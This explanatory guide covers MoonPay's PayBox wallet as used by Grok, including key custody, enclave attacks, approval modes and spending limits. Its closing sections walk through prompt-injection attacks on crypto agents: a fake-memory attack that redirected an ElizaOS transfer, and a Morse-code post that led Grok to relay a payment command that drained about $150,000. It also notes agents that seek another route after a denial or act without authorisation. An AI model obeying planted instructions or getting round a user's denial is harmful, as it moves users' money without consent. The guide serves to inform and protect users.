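In August, however, MoonPay described Kamino as PayBox's "first crypto lending and yield plugin". Both statements could be true if PayBox had no Aave plugin in July and the assistant put together the instructions for Aave's contracts itself. MoonPay hasn't explained the difference.

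MoonPay's announcement for Grok included four of the six July prompts but omitted the one about Aave. This omission is weak evidence that Aave doesn't work in Grok, because MoonPay also omitted the prompt about booking dinner, and Grigera Naón reports that Grok users can make restaurant reservations. The November plugin list doesn't settle the question either, because Solana named only projects from its own network.

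Aave's own MCP server may offer another way to connect the two. It lets an AI assistant look up rates, simulate a deposit or loan, and prepare a transaction for the user's wallet to sign. A Grok user could try adding it as a second connector and asking Grok to pass the prepared transaction to PayBox. Neither company documents that combination. Until MoonPay confirms that Aave works in Grok, anyone who tries it should check the contract on PayBox's approval screen against the addresses Aave publishes before sending any money.

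## Who controls the keys to the wallet?

PayBox users can tell their wallet what to do and export its private key, but in everyday use PayBox's systems sign the transactions. The key they use exists only in pieces, and MoonPay says that neither MoonPay nor Grok can sign alone. How well this protects the user depends on who runs the computers holding the pieces, which MoonPay doesn't disclose in its announcements, help pages or contract.

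### How two computers sign with one key

An ordinary wallet keeps the whole private key in one place. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several computers do a calculation together without showing each other their inputs. In an MPC wallet, each computer holds a share of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. Cryptographers call this threshold signing.

In a two-of-two arrangement, two computers, A and B, must both take part in signing. The example below follows Solana's type of signature, but with small numbers. Its arithmetic wraps round at 101, as a clock does at 12, while Solana's wraps round at a 76-digit number.

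1. A picks a random share, 37, and B picks 82. The private key is their sum, 119, which wraps round to 18. Neither computer ever works this out.
2. Each computer publishes a disguised version of its share. Anyone can combine the two into the wallet's public key, but nobody can work back to the shares.
3. To sign a transaction, A picks a fresh random number, 20, and B picks 65. They exchange disguised versions of these too.
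4. Both calculate a "challenge" from the transaction and the public values. Suppose it is 5.
5. A calculates 20 + 5 × 37 = 205, which wraps round to 3. B calculates 65 + 5 × 82 = 475, which wraps round to 71.
6. They add 3 and 71 to get 74, which completes the signature.

A single computer with the whole key, 18, and the random number 85 would get the same answer, because 85 + 5 × 18 = 175, which also wraps round to 74. The blockchain receives an ordinary signature, with no sign that two computers made it. Someone who steals A's share learns nothing about the key, because B's share could be any number.

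The fresh random numbers keep the shares hidden. If A used 20 again for a transaction with a challenge of 6, its answer would be 40. Anyone who saw both answers could subtract 3 from 40 to get A's share, 37. Real signing software has to avoid many such mistakes and cope with a participant that cheats. Ethereum's signatures need a more complicated procedure, because their formula multiplies secret numbers together.

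MoonPay's *What is an MPC wallet* describes a common alternative with three shares, any two of which can sign. If one share is lost, the other two can still sign and create a replacement. In a two-of-two wallet, losing a share that has no backup makes the tokens unreachable.

### What a secure enclave adds

Splitting a key gives much less protection if one company runs both computers. In the example, an administrator with access to both could read 37 and 82 and add them together.

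A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its version has no permanent storage, no way for a person to log in and no direct connection to outside networks.

An enclave can also prove which program it is running through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program. If MoonPay published PayBox's signing program and its fingerprint, outsiders could check that the enclaves were running that version and not one altered to leak the shares. MoonPay's announcements and help pages don't offer such a check.

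### Who holds the shares in PayBox?

MoonPay says the key shares sit in hardware-isolated enclaves. The technology comes from Sodot, an Israeli company founded in 2023 whose clients include the trading platform eToro and the crypto custodian BitGo. MoonPay (2026) announced its acquisition of Sodot on 28 April.

Sodot specialises in "self-hosted" products, which let a business run the signing software on its own servers and keep control of its keys. People using PayBox through Grok don't run a server, so MoonPay presumably hosts the software.

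MoonPay doesn't say on its public pages how many shares a PayBox key has, how many must sign, who holds them or what kind of enclave they sit in. Sodot's code examples show two possible designs. In one, a demonstration wallet, one share is in the user's browser and the other is on a server, and both must sign. In the other, both shares are on servers, which different companies can run in different clouds, and the user's device holds no share.

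PayBox is probably closer to the second design. Grok reaches PayBox over the internet and can act within limits without approval, so a swap could go through while the user's phone is switched off. That would require servers to hold enough key shares to produce a signature, at least for wallets that allow transactions without approval.

If MoonPay runs all of those servers, only the enclaves and their software stop it from signing alone. Splitting the key would add much more protection if an independent company ran one of the servers.

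Other wallet providers publish where they keep the key shares. Para, which supplies wallets to app developers, keeps one share on the user's device and the other in its own security hardware. Circle's *Key management* says that Circle hosts the signing computers for its "user-controlled" wallets, while the user holds a credential that authorises their use. Circle classes these wallets as non-custodial, so a user can't tell from that label where the shares are.

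### What does the passkey do?

The passkey itself probably doesn't sign the blockchain transaction. Para's *Key management* explains that the security chips in phones and laptops use a different mathematical curve from most blockchains. In Para's system, the passkey proves that the user is present, and the key shares then sign the transaction.

In Sodot's demonstration wallet, a passkey logs the user in and decrypts a backup of the user's key share. The server stores that backup but can't read it.

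A passkey may only log the user in, or it may also decrypt a key share needed for signing. This matters if someone takes over the server, because altered software could ignore a login check and sign anyway, but it couldn't finish a signature that requires a share only the user's passkey can decrypt. MoonPay doesn't say whether the PayBox passkey also unlocks a share. If Grok can act without approval, the passkey can't be necessary for every signature.

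MoonPay says that someone who breaks into a user's phone won't find enough of the key to move funds. But a thief who can unlock the phone may be able to use the passkey to approve a transaction.

### Can someone break into the enclaves?

Researchers broke into several kinds of enclave in 2025 and 2026, often by tampering with a server's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the enclave technology in AMD's server chips, cites three such attacks: BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two make different memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets an attacker bypass the enclave's protection. TEE.fail uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites Wiretap, a similar attack on Intel's enclaves.

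Most online criminals can't attach a device to a server, because that requires physical access. The people who run the data centre can, and an enclave is supposed to keep them out too.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software, without physical access, to extract a root secret from the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation statements. Someone who has the secret could forge a statement that a compromised machine is running the correct program.

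*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) is more reassuring. It says that Intel's and AMD's enclaves aren't unconditionally secure, but that the manufacturers have issued patches for known flaws and that forging an attestation takes rare expertise. However, the paper is about preventing academic fraud, and an expert has a much stronger reason to forge an attestation when a server holds the keys to many people's wallets.

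None of this research tested PayBox, and without knowing its hardware, nobody outside MoonPay can tell which attacks might apply. Putting the shares in different makes of enclave would reduce the risk, because a flaw in one make wouldn't expose all the shares. Sodot's server software supports Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but MoonPay hasn't said whether it spreads the shares between them.

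### The software that decides when to sign

Even a perfect enclave signs any request its software approves. PayBox's policy layer checks requests against the user's grant. If it wrongly accepts one, the key shares can still produce a valid signature, and the blockchain will accept it. An attacker who controls the policy software may therefore not need to steal any part of the key.

So where that software runs matters as much as where the shares are. Turnkey, another wallet provider, runs its policy and signing software inside enclaves, according to AWS. MoonPay doesn't say on its public pages whether PayBox does the same.

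The Paypers' *MoonPay acquires Sodot and launches institutional platform* lists audits of Sodot's platform by the security firms Trail of Bits, NCC Group and Halborn. It also lists a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, which concerns how well a company's security controls work over a period of time.

Those reviews are good evidence about Sodot's technology, but The Paypers reported them at the time of the acquisition, three months before PayBox launched. The reviews don't show that anyone outside MoonPay has checked PayBox's policy software, its recovery process or its connection to Grok. MoonPay's PayBox announcements and help pages mention no audit of PayBox itself.

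In its guide to MPC wallets, MoonPay advises readers to ask who holds the key shares, how many must sign, whether an independent auditor has examined the signing protocol, and whether the audit is public. PayBox users would do well to ask MoonPay the same questions before keeping much money in the wallet.

### Exporting the key

Users can export their private key from the PayBox dashboard at any time, and MoonPay says exports go only to the user, never to an AI. The best reason to call the wallet self-custodial is that users can take their key and leave PayBox.

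An export also puts the whole key in one place, which is what MPC is designed to avoid. Anyone who copies the exported key can empty the wallet without going through PayBox, and neither spending limits nor the emergency switch will stop them. A user who suspects that someone has copied the key can protect the tokens by moving them to a new wallet.

Imported wallets have the same weakness from the start. The original key may still be in an old app or on a piece of paper, and any such copy still works after PayBox splits the key. Creating a new wallet in PayBox and transferring the tokens to it gives the full benefit of MPC.

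### Can a user recover a lost wallet?

MoonPay's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract between Launchpad and the user, gives conflicting answers. Its general section on wallets says that Launchpad may be able to help recover a private key "in some circumstances" and lets users ask Launchpad to delete any encrypted backup materials it holds.

Under the PayBox section, Launchpad "cannot recover, reset, or reconstruct your private keys or key shares". This section takes priority over a second clause where the two conflict. Under a third clause, Launchpad won't store a backup of the user's private key.

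A design like Sodot's demonstration wallet could explain most of this. Launchpad would store an encrypted backup of one share of the key, and only the user's passkey could open that backup. Launchpad could then return the backup without being able to read it or rebuild the key. MoonPay hasn't confirmed that PayBox works this way.

MoonPay's FAQ page tells users to follow the "standard PayBox recovery flow set up during onboarding", but doesn't describe it. Users need to know what it involves because a recovery process is a second way into the wallet. If it relied on an emailed link, for example, someone who took over a user's email account might be able to get in without the passkey.

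The safest assumption is that Launchpad can't help. A user who loses their passkey, has no working recovery method and never exported the key could lose the tokens permanently. Keeping an exported key offline guards against that, but the user then has another copy to protect.

### MoonPay can refuse to sign

Launchpad may screen the user's wallet and the recipient's address before a transaction goes ahead. The contract then allows it to "decline to produce a signature", discard the request, or restrict or close the account. It can do this at its sole discretion and without notice, for reasons that include sanctions, financial crime and risk to its reputation. These terms contradict Roberts's statement in July that PayBox transactions don't depend on the company's permission.

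This power is compatible with Launchpad's claim that it can't sign without the user's authorisation. In the two-of-two example, B can't sign without A, but it can block a transaction by withholding its part of the answer. The contract's wording also suggests that Launchpad's systems help make the signatures, since Launchpad could hardly decline to produce them otherwise.

The blockchain doesn't require transactions to come from PayBox, so a user who has exported their key can use other software to sign a transaction that PayBox refused. They may need to have exported the key beforehand, because Launchpad can close an account without giving a reason, and the contract doesn't guarantee that the user can still export the key afterwards.

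Borrowers with a Kamino loan have particular reason to prepare for this. If PayBox refused to sign a repayment while SOL's price was falling, liquidation could begin before they found another way to repay.

### Passwords and identity documents are less protected

PayBox can store secrets, including passwords, access keys and identity documents. Splitting the wallet key does not hide these from Grok. If the user's grant allows it, PayBox sends Grok the secret in readable form. Users can require their own approval before PayBox releases a secret.

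MoonPay said in its July announcement that no party, including the AI, could "unilaterally access the user's funds or credentials". For secrets such as passwords and identity documents, that is true only until the user gives permission. A wallet signature authorises one transaction, but a password can be reused. Cutting off Grok's access in PayBox doesn't take back a password Grok has already received, so the user has to change it at the service concerned, and an identity document is much harder to replace.

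An AI agent can also use stored secrets to get around the spending limits. With an access key for a cryptocurrency exchange and suitable tools, it might be able to withdraw money from the exchange, where PayBox's wallet limits wouldn't apply. The worst secret to store would be an exported wallet key or recovery phrase, because PayBox could then give the AI the complete key that it otherwise keeps split.

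In CPO Magazine's *It's Time To Reinforce Institutional Crypto Key Management With MPC*, Sodot's chief executive criticises most secrets managers for releasing keys in plain text to any machine, service or person they successfully identify. Malicious software or an insider can then leak or misuse the key. PayBox lets users restrict which AI clients can request a secret, but those clients still receive it in plain text.

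MoonPay says PayBox returns secrets "as-is", although Sodot advertises a way to use access keys for online services without exposing them. For ordinary logins, exposing the secret is hard to avoid because a website expects the actual password. Users who only want Grok to trade or lend from their wallet don't need to store any secrets in PayBox.

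## How does a user approve a transaction, and when can Grok act alone?

Grok can move money without the user's approval for each transaction only if the user has allowed this in PayBox. Otherwise, PayBox holds each transaction until the user approves it with a passkey. MoonPay hasn't said which setting a new Grok connection starts with, so users should check before they put money in the wallet.

### One swap from start to finish

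Suppose a user has set PayBox to require approval for every transaction, and then types "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL". PayBox checks the request against Grok's grant, puts the swap on hold and informs Grok that the swap needs approval. According to MoonPay, the user then gets a notification on their phone or in their browser, reads the details, and approves or denies the swap with a passkey or biometric check. If the user approves, PayBox executes the swap, logs it and sends Grok the result.

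If the user doesn't respond before the request expires, Grok can't go ahead with it. The approval screen shows the deadline, but MoonPay doesn't publish how long users normally get.

An AI client identifies itself to PayBox with a client key, which works like a password. Grok users connect by signing in to PayBox and don't seem to handle a key, but Grok must hold some equivalent credential, so someone who took over a user's Grok account could probably send requests to PayBox. The intruder would still need the user's passkey if PayBox requires approval for every transaction, but could spend up to the user's limits if Grok can act alone.

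### What the approval screen shows

According to MoonPay, the user sees these details before deciding:

- the AI client making the request
- the wallet, card or secret it wants to use
- the merchant, website or destination address
- the amount and currency, for a payment
- the blockchain, contract, function and value, for a wallet operation
- the name of any secret, and whether the AI will receive it in readable form
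- the time the request expires

The contract is the blockchain program the transaction will use, and the function is the action that program will perform. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. Respondents found function names the hardest part of a transaction to understand. When they sign, 78% check the amount and 71% check the recipient, but few look at the network or the expiry time.

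The word "value" can mislead because on Ethereum it normally means the amount of ether sent with a transaction, which is zero when someone swaps PYUSD. MoonPay doesn't say whether PayBox uses the word that way or to mean the value of the tokens leaving the wallet.

In a second study, Qin and Duan showed 30 people simulated requests from MetaMask, a popular crypto wallet. Participants would have signed a phishing request 40% of the time and an ordinary spending request 43% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Forty percent would have given a program unlimited permission to spend their tokens, although participants rated that request the riskiest of the eight they saw.

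The same researchers built a tool that explains requests in plain language and tested it on 128 people. Those who used it spotted risky requests better than those with a standard wallet screen, and found the task less demanding.

### Grants and approval modes

To set up a grant, the user first chooses which wallets, cards and secrets Grok can use, then which operations to allow, such as signing transactions. The user can also set spending limits and restrict Grok to certain merchants, blockchains or contracts. MoonPay recommends starting with one wallet and a low spending limit.

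MoonPay doesn't list approved recipient addresses among these restrictions. It also doesn't say whether a user can allow swaps but block transfers, which both involve signing a transaction.

The last part of the grant is the approval mode. MoonPay's help pages describe three:

| Mode | Request within the limits | Request outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Always approve | PayBox asks the user | PayBox presumably refuses it |
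| Approve above limit | PayBox executes it | PayBox asks the user |
| Autonomous within policy | PayBox executes it | PayBox presumably refuses it |

MoonPay's July launch announcement lists only two modes, Always Ask and Autonomous. The Paypers' *MoonPay expands PayBox payment tool to Grok* lists the same two, while MoonPay's own Grok announcement doesn't list any.

Grok users probably get all three modes. MoonPay's help pages listed three on the day PayBox launched, and the contract, which MoonPay updated on 6 August, also lists three. "Autonomous" in the announcements could cover both modes that let the AI act without asking. But MoonPay hasn't published the options that appear when someone connects Grok.

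MoonPay is also inconsistent about what the setting applies to. According to its help pages, users choose a mode for each AI client, so Grok could have a stricter mode than Claude. The July announcement instead describes permissions for each credential, which could mean that every assistant using the same wallet follows the same rule.

None of these sources gives a default mode. The help pages say that users choose a mode when they set up a client, so there may be no default. Grok users can look for the choice when they sign in to PayBox during installation and then confirm it in the PayBox dashboard. A test payment is less reliable because PayBox might require approval for a $1 transfer but allow other transactions without it.

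MoonPay requires a new passkey approval for any change to permissions, so Grok shouldn't be able to loosen the limits the user has chosen.

### How much can Grok move under a $50 limit?

Suppose a user lets Grok act alone on transactions of up to $50 and sets no other limit. Grok could then move $1,000 within the rules by making twenty $50 transactions. At one transaction every 30 seconds, this would take about ten minutes.

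MoonPay says that users can set "spend limits" but doesn't say whether these cap each transaction, daily spending or total spending. Roberts gives the example of restricting PayBox to purchases under $100, which sounds like a limit on each purchase.

Other companies are more specific about limits. *Policies and permissions*, a guide from the payments company Lightspark, lists separate limits on each transaction, daily and monthly spending, and the number of transactions per day. Base's *Call a paid service* recommends that developers whose software pays through x402 cap total spending as well as spending on each request.

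The next table shows why the type of limit matters. It assumes the wallet holds $1,000 and Grok keeps sending $50 payments to the wrong people until it reaches a limit.

| Limits | Lost on the first day | Lost after a week |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per transaction | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $50 per transaction, $100 per day | $100 | $700 |
| $50 per transaction, $100 per day, $300 per month | $100 | $300 |
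| $50 per transaction, $200 in total | $200 | $200 |

MoonPay may not notice a sudden burst of payments. Launchpad's contract says it doesn't monitor how often an AI client sends requests and has no obligation to detect abnormal behaviour.

Asking for approval each time doesn't fully solve this problem either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a person may not be able to judge an AI agent's action from that action alone. For example, a $50 payment can look reasonable to a user who has forgotten the eleven before it. A running total on the approval screen would help, but MoonPay doesn't list one.

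MoonPay hasn't said whether swaps would count toward a total spending limit. If Grok swapped $50 back and forth 20 times and lost 0.5% each time, the swaps would add up to $1,000, but the user would be only about $5 poorer. MoonPay also hasn't said whether assistants share a limit. If Grok and Claude each had a separate $200 limit on the same wallet, the user could lose $400.

Token permissions are a more serious gap. On Ethereum and similar networks, a program usually needs the owner's permission to take tokens from a wallet. Granting that permission moves no money, so a simple spending limit might not count it. If the permission is unlimited, the program can later take the wallet's entire balance of that token without another signature from PayBox.

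Until MoonPay explains how its limits work, the safest way to limit the total Grok can spend is to limit the wallet's balance. Someone willing to risk $200 on Grok's decisions can put $200 in a separate wallet and give Grok access only to that wallet.

### What a passkey approval protects against

PayBox ties each approval to one specific operation. If Grok asks to swap $100 and the user approves, Grok can't change the amount to $1,000 afterwards. Changing the recipient, contract or function also requires a new request.

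Each approval also works only once, so someone who captures a valid approval can't reuse it in a replay attack. The Block quotes no exception for small payments, so with Always Ask, twenty payments need twenty approvals.

But PayBox can't detect whether the user has approved a bad deal. If Grok picks the wrong token or proposes a swap at a terrible price, and the screen displays the transaction correctly, PayBox will carry it out once the user approves.

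The approval screen could also be wrong. On 21 February 2025, thieves used a false screen to steal about $1.46 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that Bybit used a wallet called Safe{Wallet}, which required several people to approve each transaction. The attackers broke into the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and altered the wallet's web page.

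Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets but was actually a change that gave the attackers control of the funds. Requiring several approvals didn't help, because everyone relied on the same altered page. The staff could have checked the full details on a separate hardware device but didn't. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

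PayBox could be vulnerable to a similar attack if someone altered its approval page. A phone's passkey prompt normally names the website or app but not the payment, so the user has to trust the approval page to show the payment correctly. MoonPay doesn't describe a separate display where users can check the transaction.

Comparing the approval screen with the chat gives some protection, since Grok and PayBox run on different companies' systems. If Grok says it is sending $100 to one address and PayBox shows another, the user should deny the request. A match doesn't prove the address is correct, because Grok may have sent PayBox the same wrong address it showed in the chat.

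### Do people read what they approve?

The best evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

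The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have paid less attention than someone spending their own money. A dollar amount is also easier to understand than a programming command. And Anthropic was using the results to promote an automatic alternative. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% suggests that asking more often can make each check less effective.

People can be more careful when a request contains something meaningful to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, for example. Someone using Grok for several transactions could ask for the whole plan first, with the total cost, and then check each PayBox request against it.

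Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they had given up reviewing permission information because they were tired, overloaded or short of time. The paper suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. This would help PayBox users, who can reverse a swap at some cost but can't take back a transfer.

It also warns that an AI agent may respond to a denial by looking for another way to reach the same goal. A user who denies a swap on one trading venue could soon get a request to make the same trade on another. It's better to deny the request and also tell Grok to drop the trade.

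Turning off approval requests has its own dangers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request hadn't told the user enough about what would happen. These numbers don't show which approach is safer, because the paper examined only cases where something went wrong.

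### Should a user let Grok act alone?

The best argument for letting Grok act alone is speed. A borrower may need to repay part of a Kamino loan at 3 a.m. because the price of SOL is falling. A trader may want Grok to buy a token as soon as it reaches a certain price. Few users would want to use a passkey for every one-cent payment to an online service.

Users might also read approval requests more carefully if they received fewer of them. With "approve above limit", Grok could make small payments without asking, while the user checks the large ones.

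Anthropic's automatic system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, using an AI model to judge whether each action was safe and fit what the user asked for. MoonPay describes nothing similar in PayBox, so this result doesn't support going further there. PayBox checks requests against the user's grant, and Launchpad may also screen recipients for risks such as sanctions and financial crime. A $40 payment to the wrong person can pass both checks if nothing about the recipient looks suspicious.

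In an earlier test, Anthropic's system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important computer systems themselves. Crypto transfers usually can't be reversed, so similar caution makes sense for large payments.

Spending limits and approval requests are good at stopping different kinds of loss. Suppose PayBox asks the user to approve each of the 20 wrong $50 payments from the earlier example. If the user has a 13.6% chance of noticing each bad request, and cuts Grok off as soon as they notice one, they lose about $300 on average instead of $1,000. If the chance is only 5%, they lose about $610 on average.

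If Grok instead asked to send $1,000 to the wrong person in a single payment, the more attentive of these two users would still approve it 86% of the time, but a $50 limit would stop it. The percentages come from a programming experiment, so they can't be used to predict how PayBox users would behave. But they show why both protections are worth having. Even an inattentive user can interrupt a long series of small payments, and a limit can stop a large one that the user fails to notice.

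For someone who makes a few transactions a week, "always approve" is the better choice. Approving each one takes little effort at that rate, and the user is less likely to tire of it. People who want Grok to make many tiny payments could use "approve above limit" with a separate, nearly empty wallet.

The borrower has a harder decision, because letting Grok act alone only with Kamino's contracts might allow it to borrow more as well as repay. They need a rule like "Grok can repay my loan but not increase it". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies permissions for people without a software background, based on everyday consequences such as spending money or deleting something. PayBox's published restrictions are more technical, and MoonPay doesn't say whether they can separate repaying from borrowing.

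Letting Grok act alone also affects who is responsible for mistakes, because Launchpad's contract treats any operation within the grant as authorised by the user, even if they never saw it.

### Cutting off Grok and checking the log

Users can revoke Grok's access from the PayBox dashboard at any time, which immediately stops it from making new requests. Other assistants with their own clients keep working. If users suspect a wider problem, they can block every AI client at once with a kill switch in the account settings, and MoonPay's support team can freeze the account.

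It's safest to do this in PayBox and not just remove the connector from Grok. The PayBox dashboard also works if someone else has taken over the user's Grok account.

Revoking access or using the kill switch can't bring back money that has already moved. Unlimited token permissions can also remain active afterward. The blockchain stores them separately from PayBox's rules, so the user has to cancel them there. MoonPay doesn't say whether revoking access cancels an order to trade at a target price, so a user with open orders should check them separately.

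The user can check what happened in PayBox's audit log. It records every request, approval, denial and timeout, along with the AI client, the wallet or secret involved, and details such as the amount and contract. MoonPay describes the log as append-only, so new entries can't replace old ones. PayBox also emails these records to the user, but if Grok can act alone, the email may arrive after the money has gone.

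MoonPay doesn't list the user's prompt or Grok's reply among the things it logs, so users who may later want to know why Grok made a payment should keep the chat. They can check the payment itself on the blockchain, a public record that doesn't depend on MoonPay.

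## How could Grok prepare the wrong transaction?

Grok can misread a request, give investment advice that loses money, or act on text that someone else planted for it to read. In each case, PayBox will sign the resulting transaction if the user approves it or if it falls within the user's limits. Solana Compass reported that when MoonPay added Kamino loans, the crypto news site CoinDesk warned that AI tools are still prone to execution errors, which can be costly with live positions.

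### Misread requests

Suppose a user who owns 150 SOL types "sell 100 of my SOL", meaning $100 worth. Grok could reasonably read that as 100 tokens, worth $7,234 at the 17 November price. The user can buy the SOL back, but slippage of 0.5% each way would cost about $72, and the price may have risen in the meantime.

Grok could also choose a fake token with the right name. Anyone can issue a token and call it PYUSD, so only the token's address on the blockchain identifies the real one. If Grok chooses a fake, the user may end up with something nobody will buy.

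Choosing the wrong network is often less serious. Ethereum-compatible networks share an address format, so USDC sent to a friend on Base instead of Arbitrum will usually reach an address the friend controls. But if the recipient is an exchange that doesn't accept USDC on Base, recovering the USDC may be slow or impossible.

Neither MoonPay nor Grok's developer publishes how often Grok makes such mistakes with PayBox. The nearest figure is in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which reports a 1.7% rate of unsupported or fabricated claims in answers to factual questions, up from 0.98% for Grok 4.5. If errors were independent, someone who asked 50 such questions would have a 58% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Such errors could affect the interest rates or token addresses Grok quotes, but the test didn't involve preparing transactions.

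### Poor investment advice

Grok can also prepare the transaction a user wanted when that transaction is a bad idea. A user might ask whether to borrow against SOL to buy more SOL, do it because Grok encouraged it, and lose collateral to liquidation when the price falls.

The way a user phrases a question can affect Grok's advice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a test using pairs of conversations that differed in the beliefs the user expressed, and Grok's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs. The published example concerns UFO sightings, so the rate for investment questions could be quite different. Still, "SOL is about to double, should I borrow against mine?" is a worse prompt than one that asks for the case against borrowing.

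SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 isn't intended to make high-stakes financial decisions without appropriate human oversight and expert validation. Someone who lets Grok choose trades and sets PayBox to execute large ones automatically would ignore that warning.

Live trading contests offer limited evidence about Grok's judgement. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six AI models each traded $10,000 of real money in crypto perpetual futures. Grok 4 lost about 45%. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and four of the six models lost money. An experimental version of Grok 4.20 won a second contest soon afterwards, trading US stocks for an average gain of about 12%.

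Luck could explain results like these. Suppose a token's price has a volatility of 80% a year, and a trader with no skill holds a position worth three times their money for 17 days, about the length of the first season. The typical gain or loss would be:

80% × √(17 ÷ 365) × 3 ≈ 52%

Both Grok's loss and Qwen's gain are smaller than that. Ranking the models by skill would take many more independent trials, in both rising and falling markets. The contests also tested models that are now a year old, under Nof1's instructions, so a PayBox user can't use the results to predict returns.

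### Text written to manipulate Grok

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it looks up as one run of text, and it separates them less reliably than a person can.

X is a likely source of such text because Grok is built into it, many people discuss tokens there, and anyone can post for free. If a user asks "what are people saying about this token?", Grok may read posts by strangers, some of whom hold the token and want its price to rise. If PayBox is connected in the same chat, Grok has a way to spend money while it reads those posts.

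Web pages carry the same risk. A security researcher showed that text on a page could make Grok send a user's private data to an attacker, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

An attacker may also be able to mislead Grok without a hidden instruction, by publishing a few hundred posts that praise a worthless token. Those posts could lead Grok to report that opinion is favourable, and the user might then buy the token. Software that looks for disguised commands would not flag the posts, because they contain none.

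### Experiments with crypto agents

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested ElizaOS, free software for building AI agents that trade crypto and post on social media. They connected an agent to an X account and a wallet, and told it to engage with replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ether to another address. The agent did so, first on a test network and then on Ethereum itself with real funds.

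ElizaOS, like PayBox, keeps private keys away from the language model. That stopped the model from leaking the keys, but the model could still be tricked into requesting a payment.

As a simple defence, the researchers then marked text from X as untrusted data and instructed the model not to follow commands inside it. This stopped the original attack but failed against a stronger one, in which the attacker planted a false instruction in the agent's stored memory. In their demonstration, the attacker planted the instruction through the chat service Discord. When a different user later asked the agent on X to transfer ether, the agent sent it to the attacker's address.

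Memory attacks are a particular problem for a wallet that relies on approvals. The user has just asked for a transfer, so the approval request arrives when expected and for the right amount, with only the address wrong.

A stranger can't write directly into someone's private Grok chat, so this attack is harder there than on a shared bot. But Patlan and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which untrusted text changed the long-term memory of a personal ChatGPT account. If an assistant keeps memories between chats, a planted instruction could therefore remain in memory after the chat in which the assistant read it.

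Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks, including transfers, trades and bridges, and more than 500 attack cases. Defences based on instructions to the model still let many attacks through when the attacker had corrupted the model's memory. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on suitable examples, substantially reduced successful attacks. It also preserved the model's usefulness on single-step tasks, but buying PYUSD, bridging it and swapping it takes several steps.

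The models in that study are old by now, but newer ones still have the problem. In late 2026 the AI security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, including analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that AI systems need protection. Its benchmark also covers business workflows, so the results don't show how often attacks would succeed against crypto wallets.

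### How Grok's own wallet lost $150,000

On 4 May 2026, someone used Grok to take 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's X account. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. This happened nearly four months before PayBox came to Grok and involved a different service, Bankr, whose bot carries out crypto transactions requested in posts on X.

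Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr's founder, whom BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* identifies as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Anyone who could get Grok's account to post a command could spend from the wallet.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts and the blockchain record:

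1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which apparently gave it wider powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto says the attacker had sent it as a gift.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the plain text in a reply that tagged Bankr's bot.
4. The bot treated Grok's reply as a command and sent the tokens.

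The transfer is visible on the Base network, and 0xDeployer acknowledged it. The original post's exact wording is less certain because the post is gone and CryptoSlate couldn't inspect it.

Nobody could reverse the transaction, so recovering the funds depended on the attacker, who returned about 80% of them. At the reported values, that left $30,000 to $40,000 outstanding, which 0xDeployer said Bankr would discuss with the DRB community.

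An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to stop one AI from passing commands to another. The developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. After the theft, they added a stronger block and pointed users to existing controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies on X.

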